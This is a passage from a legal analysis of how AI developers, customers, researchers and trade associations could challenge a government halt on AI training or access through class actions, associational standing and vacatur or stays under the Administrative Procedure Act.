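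Five letters to five labs could resemble the decisions of those managers. Officials might cite a weak safeguard at one lab, stolen model weights at another and a worrying test result at a third, and a judge would have to consider each separately. But the labs could still share a legal argument, such as that export law does not cover access to a model over the internet. Pedro and Steinman's *Aggregation and the "Universal" Injunction* (2026) points out that, according to the drafters of the 1966 rule, government action may be directed at a class even if it has so far reached only one or a few members, provided that its grounds apply generally. On that view, a lab that received the first letter could seek to represent every developer exposed to the same reading of the law, though there would still have to be enough of them to form a class.

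Typicality usually follows from commonality, but a class of developers could have difficulty showing it if the named plaintiff had an unusual record. If the lab leading the case had just suffered a security breach, for example, the government would focus much of its defence on the breach, which has nothing to do with the other members.

The class must also fit one of the categories in Rule 23(b). The relevant one, Rule 23(b)(2), covers cases in which the defendant has acted on grounds that apply to the whole class, so that one injunction suits every member. The Supreme Court wrote in *Wal-Mart* that the remedy in such a case must be "indivisible". The government relied on that word against the citizenship classes, arguing that a court could protect one child at a time, so the remedy was divisible and the class improper. The same argument applies to a halt on AI training, because officials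 can stop one lab and exempt another.

Pedro and Steinman reply that the next sentence of *Wal-Mart* requires only that a single injunction give relief to each member. The Court also described civil rights suits against discrimination as prime examples of (b)(2) classes. A school board could admit one Black child and go on excluding the rest, but nobody thinks that made desegregation suits improper. Their reading seems right, because on the government's reading hardly any challenge to a federal policy could proceed as a (b)(2) class action. Marcus, in *The Class Action After Trump v. CASA* (2025), writes that federal courts have "overwhelmingly favored" certification when plaintiffs attack a uniform policy.

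The government would have a stronger position if the halt set different terms for each firm, such as separate licences with separate conditions, because the members might then need different injunctions. A class could also struggle under the test in Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *Barbara*. He thought that because the plaintiffs had attacked the citizenship order on its face, they had to show it was unlawful in every application. A halt might be unlawful for a model that drafts emails but defensible for one that finds security flaws in software. A class would do better to claim that Commerce lacked the power to act at all.

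### Drawing the class more widely

Lawyers could seek more members by defining the class by computing power, for example as every company that trains, or will train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition is objective, which Greenberg Traurig says the Tenth Circuit requires, and it covers future developers. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a class challenging limits on asylum, holding that a (b)(2) class needs only one member with standing. One judge dissented in part because the class covered millions of people who had no plan to come to the United States. A judge would presumably want evidence that the future AI developers were real companies with plans to train. A halt with a lower threshold would cover more companies, so it would be easier to challenge through a class.

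A ban on releasing open-weight models would affect far more people, because thousands of companies, academics and hobbyists publish modified versions of other developers' models. They would share an obvious legal question. Foreign developers might not qualify as class members if the claim rested on free speech, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Such a class would not help a lab that keeps its weights private.

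Business customers are also numerous enough to form a class. But their losses vary, as the parents' did in the citizenship cases. One company loses a coding assistant, while another loses the model its whole product depends on. The customers could answer that a ban on use harms them all in the same way, by denying them access. If a judge accepted this, the class might win a broader order than a lab suing alone. Complete relief for every business customer of a banned model would mean letting the developer supply all of them, which would leave little of the ban in force. Customers would have a weaker case against a halt on training, because it takes no existing model away from them.

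Researchers could also form a class. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), six University of California researchers sued on behalf of other researchers whose grants federal agencies had cancelled. The Ninth Circuit kept the injunction for those who said that agencies had punished them for their viewpoints. It ended the injunction for those who had received unexplained form letters, because their claims amounted to contract disputes, which belong in a different court. The case shows that people who received similar letters can get different results. A halt on AI research would not raise the same contract problem unless it worked through grants.

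The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have suited a class action better than most halts. It restricted access by nationality, so every foreign user of Fable 5 lost access for the same reason, and Anthropic's foreign employees alone may have numbered more than forty, which is usually enough for a class. An injunction protecting all foreign users would have blocked the entire restriction. Anthropic would still have had to turn the model back on, but it clearly wanted to.

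### Developers who gain from a halt

Adequacy of representation would be difficult to show for a class of AI developers, because some of them might benefit from a halt. The lab with the best model on the market would keep that position while nobody could train a better one. A lab a year behind might also benefit if it could keep training below the threshold while the leaders could not advance. Other developers might think the halt was right.

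The Eleventh Circuit dealt with a similar conflict in *Valley Drug v. Geneva* (2003). Companies that had bought the blood-pressure drug Hytrin alleged that its maker had paid rivals to delay cheaper generic versions. Three national wholesalers had made more than half of the purchases, and they may have profited from the delay because pharmacies often buy generics directly from manufacturers. The court reasoned that a class cannot include members who benefit from the conduct that harms the others, so it vacated the class certification and sent the case back for evidence on who had gained.

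The Third Circuit declined to follow *Valley Drug* in *In re K-Dur* (2012). Antitrust law lets a buyer recover an overcharge even if it made the money back elsewhere, so the court reasoned that all the buyers had the same interest in winning. That reasoning depends on the rules for damages, so it would not help a class seeking an injunction that ends a halt for everyone, including the firms that profit from the halt. The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Bieneman v. City of Chicago* (1988) is closer to that situation. A landowner near O'Hare airport wanted to represent his neighbours in a suit over noise and pollution, and the court upheld the refusal to certify a class partly because some of those neighbours gained from being near a busy airport.

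A developer that only disapproves of the lawsuit is a smaller obstacle to class certification. In *United States Fidelity & Guaranty v. Lord* (1978), the Eighth Circuit wrote that a class does not fail just because some members would prefer to leave a violation of their rights unremedied. A lab that supports a halt on safety grounds therefore might not prevent certification, but a lab whose revenue rises during the halt might. A judge could find it hard to tell whether a lab's objection is based on safety or revenue.

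These conflicts matter more in a (b)(2) class because its members have no right to notice or to leave. In a class action for damages, a developer could opt out and sue alone. Pedro and Steinman note that a judge may, but need not, let members of a (b)(2) class leave too. A judge could also exclude firms that are already suing from the class. The trial judge in *Califano v. Yamasaki* excluded residents of Hawaii and eastern Pennsylvania, where similar cases were under way.

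If the class loses at final judgment, the loss binds every member, so even a lab that took no part in the case could not raise the same challenge before a different judge. In *Cooper v. Federal Reserve Bank* (1984), however, the Supreme Court let class members bring later claims that depend on their own circumstances, so a lab could still argue that officials had misjudged its model. It probably could not argue again that Commerce had no power to impose a halt. If the judge refuses to certify the class, the other developers can still sue.

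The largest labs would probably not want anyone else to make that argument. But any affected developer can propose a class, and a small company might file first and ask to represent the industry. The largest labs could then oppose certification alongside the government.

### Relief before certification

Class certification can take months, much longer than the Fable 5 shutdown lasted. A class would need the court either to certify it very quickly or to issue an injunction protecting its proposed members before certification.

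Courts can certify a class quickly. In March 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., certified a class of Venezuelan detainees on the day they sued, though the Supreme Court later overturned his order because the detainees had to sue where the government was holding them. In New Hampshire, Laplante took less than two weeks to certify the class in *Barbara* and called his certification "provisional". Neibart argues in *What Nobody's Talking About in the Birthright Citizenship Case* that members of a provisional class are not yet proper parties. They benefit if the class wins, but a loss does not bind them, which was one of the *CASA* majority's complaints about universal injunctions. The government made a related objection in *Barbara*, accusing the plaintiffs of trying to bypass normal certification.

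According to Neibart, Marcus answers that judges who provisionally certify a class are still certifying it, and that they call the certification provisional because the rule lets them revise any class before final judgment. Laplante wrote that provisional certification "does not lower the bar", which supports Marcus. But he also cited a case about an uncertified class in a footnote, and Neibart takes this as a sign that the judge saw little difference between provisional certification and none. Lawyers for a class of AI developers could avoid the dispute by requesting ordinary certification along with the injunction and supplying the evidence to support certification.

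In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, decided in May 2025, a month before *CASA*, the Supreme Court temporarily stopped the government from deporting a proposed class of Venezuelans. The Court did not first decide whether to certify the class, writing that courts "may issue temporary relief to a putative class", meaning one that no judge has certified yet. Justice Alito dissented because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would probably meet the usual requirements for certification. In Harvard Law School's *Supreme Court decision an enormous assistance to plaintiffs seeking relief*, William Rubenstein, a professor there, called the holding "the law of the land" for the time being.

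The reasoning in *A.A.R.P.* may not extend to a lab under an AI halt. The Court acted to preserve its own jurisdiction, because it might have been unable to help the men once the government sent them to a foreign prison. A lab under a halt remains under the court's jurisdiction and can switch its model back on if it wins. The lab would lose money and perhaps its lead. Those losses are ordinary grounds for a preliminary injunction, but they do not threaten the court's power to decide the case.

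The Eighth Circuit shared the worry about loose certification that Alito had expressed in *CASA*. *Tincher v. Noem* (2026) concerned federal agents' treatment of people who had observed and protested against immigration enforcement in Minnesota. A district judge had issued an order protecting an uncertified class. The appeals court suspended it, calling it "just a universal injunction by another name". The court left open whether courts may ever protect an uncertified class and held that this one had "no chance of getting certified". A court could also refuse to certify a class of five AI developers solely because it is too small to meet the numerosity requirement.

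Plaintiffs are in a stronger position once a judge has certified the class. In *Pacito v. Trump* (2026), a challenge to the suspension of refugee admissions, the government argued that an injunction for certified classes was broad enough to amount to a universal injunction. Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2026 First Quarter Update* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that *CASA* had not affected class-wide injunctions. The court quoted Alito's statement in his concurrence that the end of universal injunctions "does nothing to disrupt Rule 23's requirements". Alito meant this as a warning to judges, but it also fairly describes what *CASA* decided. The government can appeal a class injunction immediately and can also ask the appeals court to review the certification.

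### Suing through a trade association

Associational standing lets an organisation sue over its members' injuries without class certification or a minimum number of members. Under the usual test, from *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), an association may sue if at least one member could have sued alone, if the interests at stake are germane to the association's purpose, and if neither the claim nor the remedy requires members to take part individually. A request to lift a halt should satisfy the last condition, because the judge would not need to calculate each company's losses.

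Much would depend on which association sued. NetChoice, a technology trade group that has challenged many state internet laws, would have little difficulty showing that a halt concerned its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum might struggle to show this, because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models, and a suit to lift a halt imposed for safety reasons does not obviously fall within that work. The members would also have to agree to sue, and an association whose largest members disagreed might do nothing.

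Under *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the association would have to identify at least one injured member. The Second Circuit requires a real name, while the Tenth Circuit has accepted pseudonyms. This difference matters little for frontier developers, because officials could probably identify a pseudonymous company from the size of its training run. Other members could stay out of the case more easily, at least until the judge had to decide whom the order protected.

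Courts have differed on which of an association's members, if any, are covered by the relief it wins, and *CASA* did not settle the question. In *Mock v. Garland* (2023), a challenge to a federal rule on pistol braces, the Fifth Circuit confirmed that an injunction covered the members of a gun-rights group and the customers of a company that had sued. In 2024, a Texas judge protected the U.S. Chamber of Commerce from a federal ban on noncompete agreements but did not extend his preliminary injunction to its members. After *CASA*, a Louisiana judge ruled for several gun groups in *Reese v. ATF*, but his initial judgment covered only people who had belonged to the groups when the suit began almost five years earlier. He also told the groups to give the government a verified list of those members.

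The government would probably seek the same limits in a suit by an AI trade association. A developer that joined after the halt began might get no protection, and one that wanted to stay anonymous might have to appear on a list of members. These limits would be inconvenient for an association with thousands of small members, but an association of frontier labs could name every member in the complaint and remove most of the doubt about who is protected.

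Justice Thomas doubts that associations should be able to sue for their members at all. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about the abortion pill mifepristone, he argued that an association with no injury of its own is asserting someone else's rights, which courts ordinarily forbid. He also objected that the doctrine lets an association seek relief for its whole membership by showing that one member was injured. No other justice joined his opinion, and *Hunt* remains binding on the lower courts.

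In *United Auto Workers v. Brock* (1986), the government asked the Court to make associations use class actions instead. The Court refused, partly because an association brings money and expertise that a group of strangers may lack. It added that a loss might not bind the members if the association had represented them badly. That possibility gives a lab an advantage over a class action, but it also exposes association suits to Justice Barrett's complaint about universal injunctions, that their stakes are one-sided.

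Congress could also limit these suits. The No Rogue Rulings Act, which the House passed in April 2025, would generally limit a district court's injunction to the party seeking it and the people that party represents under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Those people would include members of a certified class but might not include an association's members, because an association's right to sue for its members comes from *Hunt* rather than the rules.

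Under current law, an association suit still works better for AI developers than a class action. An association with five members can sue on the first day, without showing a judge that its members are numerous enough to form a class, and a lab that dislikes the case can resign. Rivals that profit from the halt are less of an obstacle, because the judge does not have to certify that the members' interests match. However, developers outside the association get no relief, and a small developer might not be able to afford the membership fee. The association would be wise to sue with at least one lab as a co-plaintiff, because that lab would keep its injunction if an appeals court later refused to protect the other members.

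## Vacatur and stays under the Administrative Procedure Act

A class of AI developers may be too small to certify, and an association's injunction may protect only its members. If an agency imposed the halt by rule, a developer can avoid both problems by seeking vacatur, a court order canceling the rule. Vacatur frees every firm the rule covers, including any that opposed the lawsuit. *CASA* did not limit vacatur and lower courts still grant it, but in October 2026 the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to end or restrict it.

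### How vacatur works

Vacatur leaves officials with no rule to enforce but, unlike an injunction, does not order anyone to do anything. In April 2022, for example, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of Florida vacated the federal rule requiring masks on planes and trains. Major airlines made masks optional within hours.

The Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that vacatur is only as broad as the action it cancels. Cancelling a student-loan regulation can affect millions of borrowers, while cancelling an Army Corps of Engineers permit may affect only the company that wanted it. Likewise, cancelling a letter to a single AI lab may affect only that lab.

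To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff must win the case and show, among other things, that money could not repair its injury and that the order would serve the public interest. To get vacatur, it traditionally needs to show only that the agency acted unlawfully. But vacatur leaves the agency free to try again with a better rule, and officials who do so are not in contempt. Courts sometimes grant both for this reason.

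If Congress authorized vacatur in the APA, it did so in Section 706(2), under which a reviewing court "shall" "hold unlawful and set aside agency action" that is, for example, arbitrary or contrary to law. Before judgment, Section 705 allows a court to "postpone the effective date of an agency action" or to preserve the parties' position "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury". Judges usually apply the same test to a Section 705 stay as to a preliminary injunction.

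In most APA cases, a court can review only final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A proposed rule or a warning in a speech would not normally qualify. An agency in a hurry might issue its halt as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Such a rule is still final agency action, as Judge Andrew Oldham pointed out in the Fifth Circuit's *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026), so developers could challenge it on the day it appeared.

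A judge who finds a rule unlawful may also send it back to the agency but leave it in force while the agency fixes it, which is called remand without vacatur. Under a test from the D.C. Circuit's *Allied-Signal* decision (1993), judges consider how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling the rule would cause. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice, but lower courts generally accept it in limited circumstances. A developer could therefore win its case and still be unable to train its model while the agency fixes the rule.

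### The ban on noncompete agreements

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to ban nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. The ban was due to take effect on 4 September. Employers challenged it in three federal courts.

| Date in 2024 | Case | Court | Ruling | Who was protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | *Ryan v. FTC* | Northern Texas | Preliminary relief granted | The plaintiffs only |
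| 23 July | *ATS Tree Services v. FTC* | Eastern Pennsylvania | Preliminary relief refused | Nobody |
| 15 August | *Properties of the Villages v. FTC* | Middle Florida | Preliminary injunction granted | The plaintiff only |
| 20 August | *Ryan v. FTC* | Northern Texas | Rule set aside after final judgment | Every employer |

The judges disagreed about whether the FTC had the power to issue the rule. In Texas, Judge Ada Brown thought it probably did not, but in July she protected only the tax-services firm Ryan and the business groups in the case. She declined to grant nationwide relief because the plaintiffs had not explained why they needed it. The Pennsylvania judge thought the FTC did have the power and left a small company, ATS Tree Services, subject to the ban. In mid-August, the ban was therefore set to apply to nearly every employer except the few that had won in Texas and Florida.

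Brown's final judgment on 20 August cancelled the rule for everyone. ATS Tree Services had lost its own motion four weeks earlier, but the judgment freed it from the rule just as it freed Ryan. The FTC appealed but dropped the appeal in September 2025, under new leadership. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni 2026) counts the case among several recent ones in which broad relief depended on the APA.

Ryan sued on the day the FTC voted, and the case still took 119 days to reach vacatur. The employers could wait that long because the FTC had delayed the ban's effective date until 120 days after publication. An AI halt would probably take effect much sooner, perhaps immediately, so developers would depend more on a Section 705 stay. Brown's July order shows their lawyers that a judge who thinks a rule is unlawful may still protect only the plaintiffs if nobody explains why others need protection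 too.

### Why "set aside" might mean cancel for everyone

Supporters of vacatur rely first on the wording of Section 706(2). It tells courts to set aside unlawful "agency action", which Congress defined to include a rule, so supporters argue that a court acts on the rule itself, no matter who sued. In *Corner Post* (2024), a case about the deadline for challenging old regulations, Justice Kavanaugh quoted a 1933 law dictionary that defined "set aside" as "cancel, annul, or revoke". Congress had also used the phrase beside "annul" in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let courts review orders of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Section 705, which lets courts postpone the effective date of an agency action, offers some further support, since a rule normally has one effective date for everyone.

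Another argument is that courts review agencies much as appeals courts review trial courts. Judges reviewing a rule generally consider only the record the agency compiled, just as an appeals court considers only the trial record. On this "appellate model", a court that vacates a rule cancels the rule itself, as an appeals court cancels a judgment by vacating it. Some scholars conclude that vacatur is not a remedy and so is not subject to the limits on remedies.

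The Justice Department replied to this comparison in its *En Banc Brief for Appellants* (2025) in the *Texas Medical* case, pointing out that appeals courts generally vacate a judgment only for the parties who appealed and leave it standing for co-defendants who did not. This is a good reply, but a rule is one text addressed to everybody, unlike a damages award, which is a set of obligations owed by particular people. The appellate model explains why judges came to use the word "vacate" for rules, but helps less in deciding how far a vacatur should reach.

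The strongest argument for vacatur is probably that courts have long used it. The Congressional Research Service estimates that courts have vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946, though many of these must have concerned only one party. By 1989 the D.C. Circuit was calling vacatur "the ordinary result" when a court finds a regulation unlawful. At a Supreme Court argument in 2022, Chief Justice John Roberts, who used to sit on the D.C. Circuit, joked that its judges vacate rules "five times before breakfast". In January 2022 the Supreme Court itself suspended for every employer a federal rule requiring large companies to have their workers vaccinated or tested for Covid.

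The weight of practice after the APA's enactment in 1946 is disputed, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that Section 706 codified the way courts reviewed agencies before then. Sohoni argues that *CASA* makes later practice more relevant, because Justice Barrett relied on American cases decided decades after the Judiciary Act of 1789 to preserve *Ex parte Young*, the 1908 case on injunctions against officials. On this argument, if later cases can help explain the Judiciary Act, cases decided after the APA should help explain it too. Sohoni's examples of universal relief begin in 1954, when the Supreme Court affirmed an order cancelling federal rules on radio and television giveaway programmes.

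If early practice matters, it supports vacatur much more strongly than it supported the universal injunction. *CASA* ignored sixty years of universal injunctions because they came too late, and opponents can argue the same about vacatur. But the first universal injunction came 174 years after the Judiciary Act, while Sohoni's first example came only eight years after the APA.

Kavanaugh added a practical argument for vacatur in *Corner Post*. The plaintiff, a North Dakota truck stop, objected to a Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The rule regulated the banks that charged the fees, not the shops that paid them, so an order forbidding the Federal Reserve to enforce it against the truck stop would have been useless. Without vacatur, Kavanaugh wrote, people whom a rule harms but does not regulate would often have no remedy.

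Many customers of AI companies would be in the truck stop's position. If a rule stopped developers from offering a model that a hospital used, an order protecting only the hospital from penalties would not help it. Vacatur would let the developer offer the model again. An injunction could do the same if the judge accepted that complete relief required it. Kavanaugh's argument therefore shows that some plaintiffs need broad relief, but not that everyone should get it.

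### Why it might not

The Justice Department first adopted an official position against vacatur in 2018, during the first Trump administration. The Biden administration defended the same position at the Supreme Court in 2022, where Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical". Any administration has reason to favor this position because it leaves the administration's rules in force for everyone who has not sued.

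The government's main argument against vacatur starts from Section 703 of the APA, which covers the "form" of a lawsuit against an agency and mentions declaratory judgments, injunctions and habeas corpus, but not vacatur. Justice Gorsuch made this argument in *United States v. Texas* (2023), a case about immigration enforcement, in an opinion joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett. He found it odd that Congress would list the ordinary remedies in Section 703 and then put a more powerful one in Section 706, headed "Scope of review".

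On this reading, a court that sets a rule aside merely disregards it when deciding the case. Similarly, a judge who finds a statute unconstitutional refuses to apply it against the person in court but does not delete it. Gorsuch also noted that Section 706(2) requires courts to set aside unlawful "findings" and "conclusions", and it is strange to speak of vacating a finding of fact.

Supporters of vacatur answer that Section 703 describes how to bring a case, while Section 706 describes what the court must do if the plaintiff is right. They can also point out that a court that holds a rule unlawful will already disregard it, so if "set aside" means only "disregard", it adds nothing to "hold unlawful". Gorsuch's point about findings is also weaker than it looks, because appeals courts regularly speak of setting aside a trial judge's findings, though they do so when deciding a single case,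 which fits his reading reasonably well.

The historical evidence for vacatur is disputed. John Harrison of the University of Virginia has argued that vacatur of rules was unknown when Congress passed the APA and for at least two decades afterwards, and his colleague Aditya Bamzai has also questioned its historical basis. Ilan Wurman of the University of Minnesota adds evidence from two laws that Congress passed on the same day in 1938, according to the abstract reproduced by Solum (2026) in *Wurman on “Set Aside”*. While debating the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, legislators considered whether single judges should have something like a power of universal vacatur, and changed the text to avoid it. The Fair Labor Standards Act allowed a court to set aside a regulation only as far as it applied to "the petitioner".

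The labour law could equally support the other side. If "set aside" already meant "set aside for the plaintiff", Congress had no need to say so in 1938. Congress also left the limiting words out when it wrote the APA eight years later. Wurman's evidence about the food and drug law is harder to answer, because it suggests that legislators knew the danger of giving one judge this power and did not want to do so.

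In a concurrence in *Texas Medical*, Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit accepted that a court may cancel an order against a party, but thought that cancelling a rule for nonparties conflicts with the limited role that Article III gives judges. Payne and Canaparo (2026) devote a working paper to whether vacatur is unconstitutional. A ruling that it is would also stop Congress from restoring it, whereas a ruling against vacatur based on the words "set aside" would not.

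The same case also gave the government a good example of unfairness. A trade association representing more than 93% of the American air ambulance industry challenged a medical billing rule in a Washington, D.C., court and lost. Before that ruling, some of its members and their affiliates had brought similar claims in Texas. The Texas judge disagreed with the Washington judge on one claim and vacated the provision it challenged nationwide. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit decided that the provision was lawful. Supporters of vacatur could reply that the appeal corrected the mistake, but the correction took about three years.

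### Limiting vacatur to complete relief

The Justice Department's fallback argument is that even if the APA allows vacatur, the same limits should apply to it as to an injunction. A court would cancel a rule only as far as necessary to give the plaintiff complete relief. The government points out that the APA preserves a court's power to refuse relief on equitable grounds and defines agency action to include "the whole or a part" of a rule. It reads "a part" to cover the rule's application to particular people.

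That reading of "a part" is strained. Judges often vacate one section of a rule and leave the rest in force, but the vacated section then no longer applies to anyone. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, has also questioned how a court could send a rule back to the agency for only some people. The agency has one rule to reconsider, and it would be odd for the same text to be finished for some people and unfinished for others.

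The equitable argument is better. Courts already withhold vacatur when it would be too disruptive, so they evidently have some discretion over the remedy. If a judge may leave an unlawful rule in force for everyone, it is not obvious why the judge could not set it aside for the plaintiff alone. The argument is especially strong for stays under Section 705, because its text ties a stay to preventing irreparable injury. The government can argue that this means the plaintiff's injury, but its opponents can respond that a court prevents that injury by postponing the rule's effective date, which is the same for everyone.

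The middle position would leave vacatur intact in cases like *Corner Post*, where no narrower remedy would help the plaintiff. The Congressional Research Service gives the opposite example of one bank that challenges capital requirements for all banks. A court could forbid the agency to enforce the requirements against only that bank. A ban on large training runs is more like the bank's case than *Corner Post*.

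### What courts have done since CASA

Lower courts have mostly continued to vacate rules since *CASA*. JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* describes vacating a rule for everyone as the longstanding approach of the D.C. Circuit and other appeals courts. *CASA* did not overrule those courts' precedents.

*City of Columbus v. Kennedy* was an early test of Section 705. Columbus, Baltimore, Chicago and two organisations challenged a rule tightening enrolment in the Affordable Care Act's health insurance marketplaces. On 22 August 2025, eight weeks after *CASA* and three days before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Brendan Hurson in Maryland stayed seven of its provisions. The government wanted the stay to protect only the plaintiffs, but he applied it nationwide.

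The Maryland case was still being briefed six months after the stay. In February 2026, an order in the Fourth Circuit's *City of Columbus v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026) extended the briefing schedule. The same day, the government filed its *Defendants’ Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the district court, asking Hurson to uphold the rule. Six months could be most of an AI model's useful life, so the ruling on the stay may matter more to a developer than the final judgment.

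Courts can also use Section 705 to suspend a policy that has been in force for years. In May 2026, in *Louisiana v. FDA*, the Fifth Circuit suspended nationwide a 2023 change that let patients obtain the abortion pill mifepristone without an in-person visit. The Supreme Court put that order on hold later that month. A developer facing a halt already in effect could cite the Fifth Circuit's order to show that it is not too late for a stay, but the case also shows how quickly a nationwide order can reach the Supreme Court.

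The leading decision since *CASA* is *Texas Medical*, which the full Fifth Circuit decided on 11 August 2026. Medical providers had challenged the method for calculating a payment figure used in disputes between insurers and providers. The court held parts of the method unlawful and confirmed that vacatur is the "default remedy" under the APA in that circuit. The government warned that vacatur would cause serious disruption because insurers would need considerable time to recalculate the figures. The court answered that the APA contains no "too-big-to-vacate principle", and that the agencies could avoid chaos by choosing not to enforce the law strictly while insurers recalculated.

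Nine of the seventeen judges joined the opinion in full. One of them, Ho, wrote a concurrence restating Gorsuch's argument against universal vacatur, but he agreed to follow circuit precedent allowing it because his colleagues had no present interest in revisiting that precedent.

The Justice Department has itself accepted universal vacatur of a rule it disliked. On 22 June 2026 Texas sued the department over a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges put some deportation cases aside. Within hours the two sides jointly asked the judge, Reed O'Connor, to rule for Texas. He vacated the rule nationwide the same day and permanently barred the department from adopting anything similar. Both sides waived appeal. According to *Bonus 259* (Vladeck, 2026), three cities and a legal services provider tried to defend the rule, but O'Connor held that they lacked standing, and on 27 October the Supreme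 Court refused their emergency request in one sentence.

A later administration could use the same method to end an AI halt it inherited. A friendly state or developer would sue, the government would agree that the halt was unlawful, and a judge could cancel it within a day. The agency would avoid the months of public comment it might otherwise need to repeal the rule. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue might be unable to get a hearing.

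The Supreme Court may soon decide whether vacatur remains available. On 14 October 2026 the government asked it to review *Texas Medical* and decide whether Section 706(2) authorises universal vacatur of agency rules "and, if so, in what circumstances". The second half of that question would let the justices adopt the middle position. The response was due on 13 November. As of early December 2026, the justices are not known to have decided whether to take the case.

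The Supreme Court will probably agree to review the question of vacatur. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) puts the chance at 76%, using a statistical model in which about 4% of petitions succeed on average. The model gives weight to the federal government having filed the petition. Nicholas Bagley, a University of Michigan law professor who is critical of vacatur, said in Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* that the question "seems to cry out for Supreme Court review".

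The outcome is harder to predict. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett have expressed doubts about universal vacatur. Kavanaugh has defended it in detail, and Roberts and Jackson challenged the government's position at the 2022 argument. Sotomayor and Kagan dissented in *CASA*, which suggests they would be reluctant to remove another broad remedy. Together with Kavanaugh, Roberts and Jackson, they would form a majority for keeping vacatur, so the government would need to persuade at least one of the five even if Alito sided with it. The middle position might appeal to Roberts because it would restrict vacatur without declaring decades of practice unlawful.

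Levin told Reuters that if the government won, challengers would take longer to eliminate unlawful rules, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026). Bamzai said agencies could keep enforcing a rule against everyone except the plaintiffs, potentially for years.

Congress could settle the matter sooner. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that at least one pending bill would limit vacatur to the parties. It also suggested that Congress could protect the remedy by adding the word "vacate" or "annul" to Section 706. Any bill not enacted by early January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

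### A rule against large training runs

Suppose the Commerce Department publishes an interim final rule that bans training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, effective that day. Suppose also that the APA applies. This is far from certain, because the APA does not cover the president and Congress exempted many export-control decisions from it. One lab sues and asks for a stay under Section 705.

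A lab can sue in Washington, D.C., where the department is based, or where the lab is headquartered, and the choice would matter. The D.C. Circuit treats vacatur as the ordinary result of an unlawful rule. A developer based in Texas could rely on the Fifth Circuit's even firmer precedent in *Texas Medical*.

If the judge stayed the whole rule, every lab and university researcher could resume training that day, and cloud providers could rent out machines for large runs without asking which customers had sued. A stay would also avoid the careful drafting that a party-only injunction needs to cover each supplier. Each developer would have a reason to let another one sue, but a lawsuit costs little compared with a large training run, so at least one lab would probably go ahead.

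The government would ask the judge to protect only the plaintiff. It could argue that officials can easily let one lab train while stopping the others, so a broader stay is not "necessary to prevent irreparable injury". Existing practice favours the lab, but the middle position would hurt developers most on this point. A customer suing alongside the lab might not help much, because the customer's injury would end once its own supplier could train.

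At final judgment, the remedy would depend partly on why the rule was unlawful. If Commerce had no authority to restrict training, a better explanation could not fix the problem, and a judge would have little reason to leave the rule in force. If Commerce had authority but failed to explain why it chose 10²⁶ operations, the judge might send the rule back without cancelling it. The government would stress the disruption factor of the *Allied-Signal* test, arguing that if the rule were cancelled, labs could train dangerous models before Commerce fixed it.

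The Fifth Circuit's answer to that kind of warning would not work as well for a halt. In *Texas Medical*, the agencies could soften the effects of vacatur by being lenient with insurers for a while. The discretion to be lenient would not let officials keep enforcing a halt that a court had vacated. A judge worried about leaving no restrictions in place could delay the vacatur for a few weeks, or vacate the ban on training while keeping any separate requirements to report large runs or secure model weights.

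Skipping public comment could also count against the government. An agency may skip it for good cause, and an urgent security threat might qualify. But in *Texas Medical* the Fifth Circuit was unsympathetic to agencies that had issued a rule without comment and then complained of lacking information. A judge might ask why Commerce had not at least consulted the handful of companies that train models of this size. If the missing comment period was the only error, Commerce could take comments and then reissue the same ban.

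Commerce could also send a letter to each lab that the old rule had stopped, which would be quicker than issuing a new rule. Vacatur would not forbid the letters, because they would be new agency actions. A careful lab would therefore also ask for an injunction forbidding officials to stop its training by other means on the same legal theory. The injunction would protect only that lab, but it would remain in force even if the Supreme Court later decided that judges may not cancel a rule for everyone.

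## Halts that the Administrative Procedure Act does not reach

The government can often keep a halt outside the APA, and so prevent vacatur, by choosing who issues it and which statute to cite. The president's own orders and most export-control decisions fall outside the act. Some other statutes send every challenge to a single appeals court. A developer can still sue, but it may need different claims, and a win may protect only the companies that sued.

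### Orders from the president

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census because the Commerce Department counted overseas federal employees, mostly military, in their home states. The APA's definition of an agency does not mention the president, and the Court would not include him without an express statement from Congress.

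Massachusetts could not use the APA against Commerce either. Commerce reports the census figures to the president, who then tells Congress how many seats each state gets. The Court reasoned that Commerce's report had no direct effect on anyone until the president acted, so it was not final agency action. The same problem could arise if a statute let the president order an AI training halt on Commerce's advice. A developer could not use the APA to challenge the advice, because it would not be final, or the halt, because the president would have ordered it.

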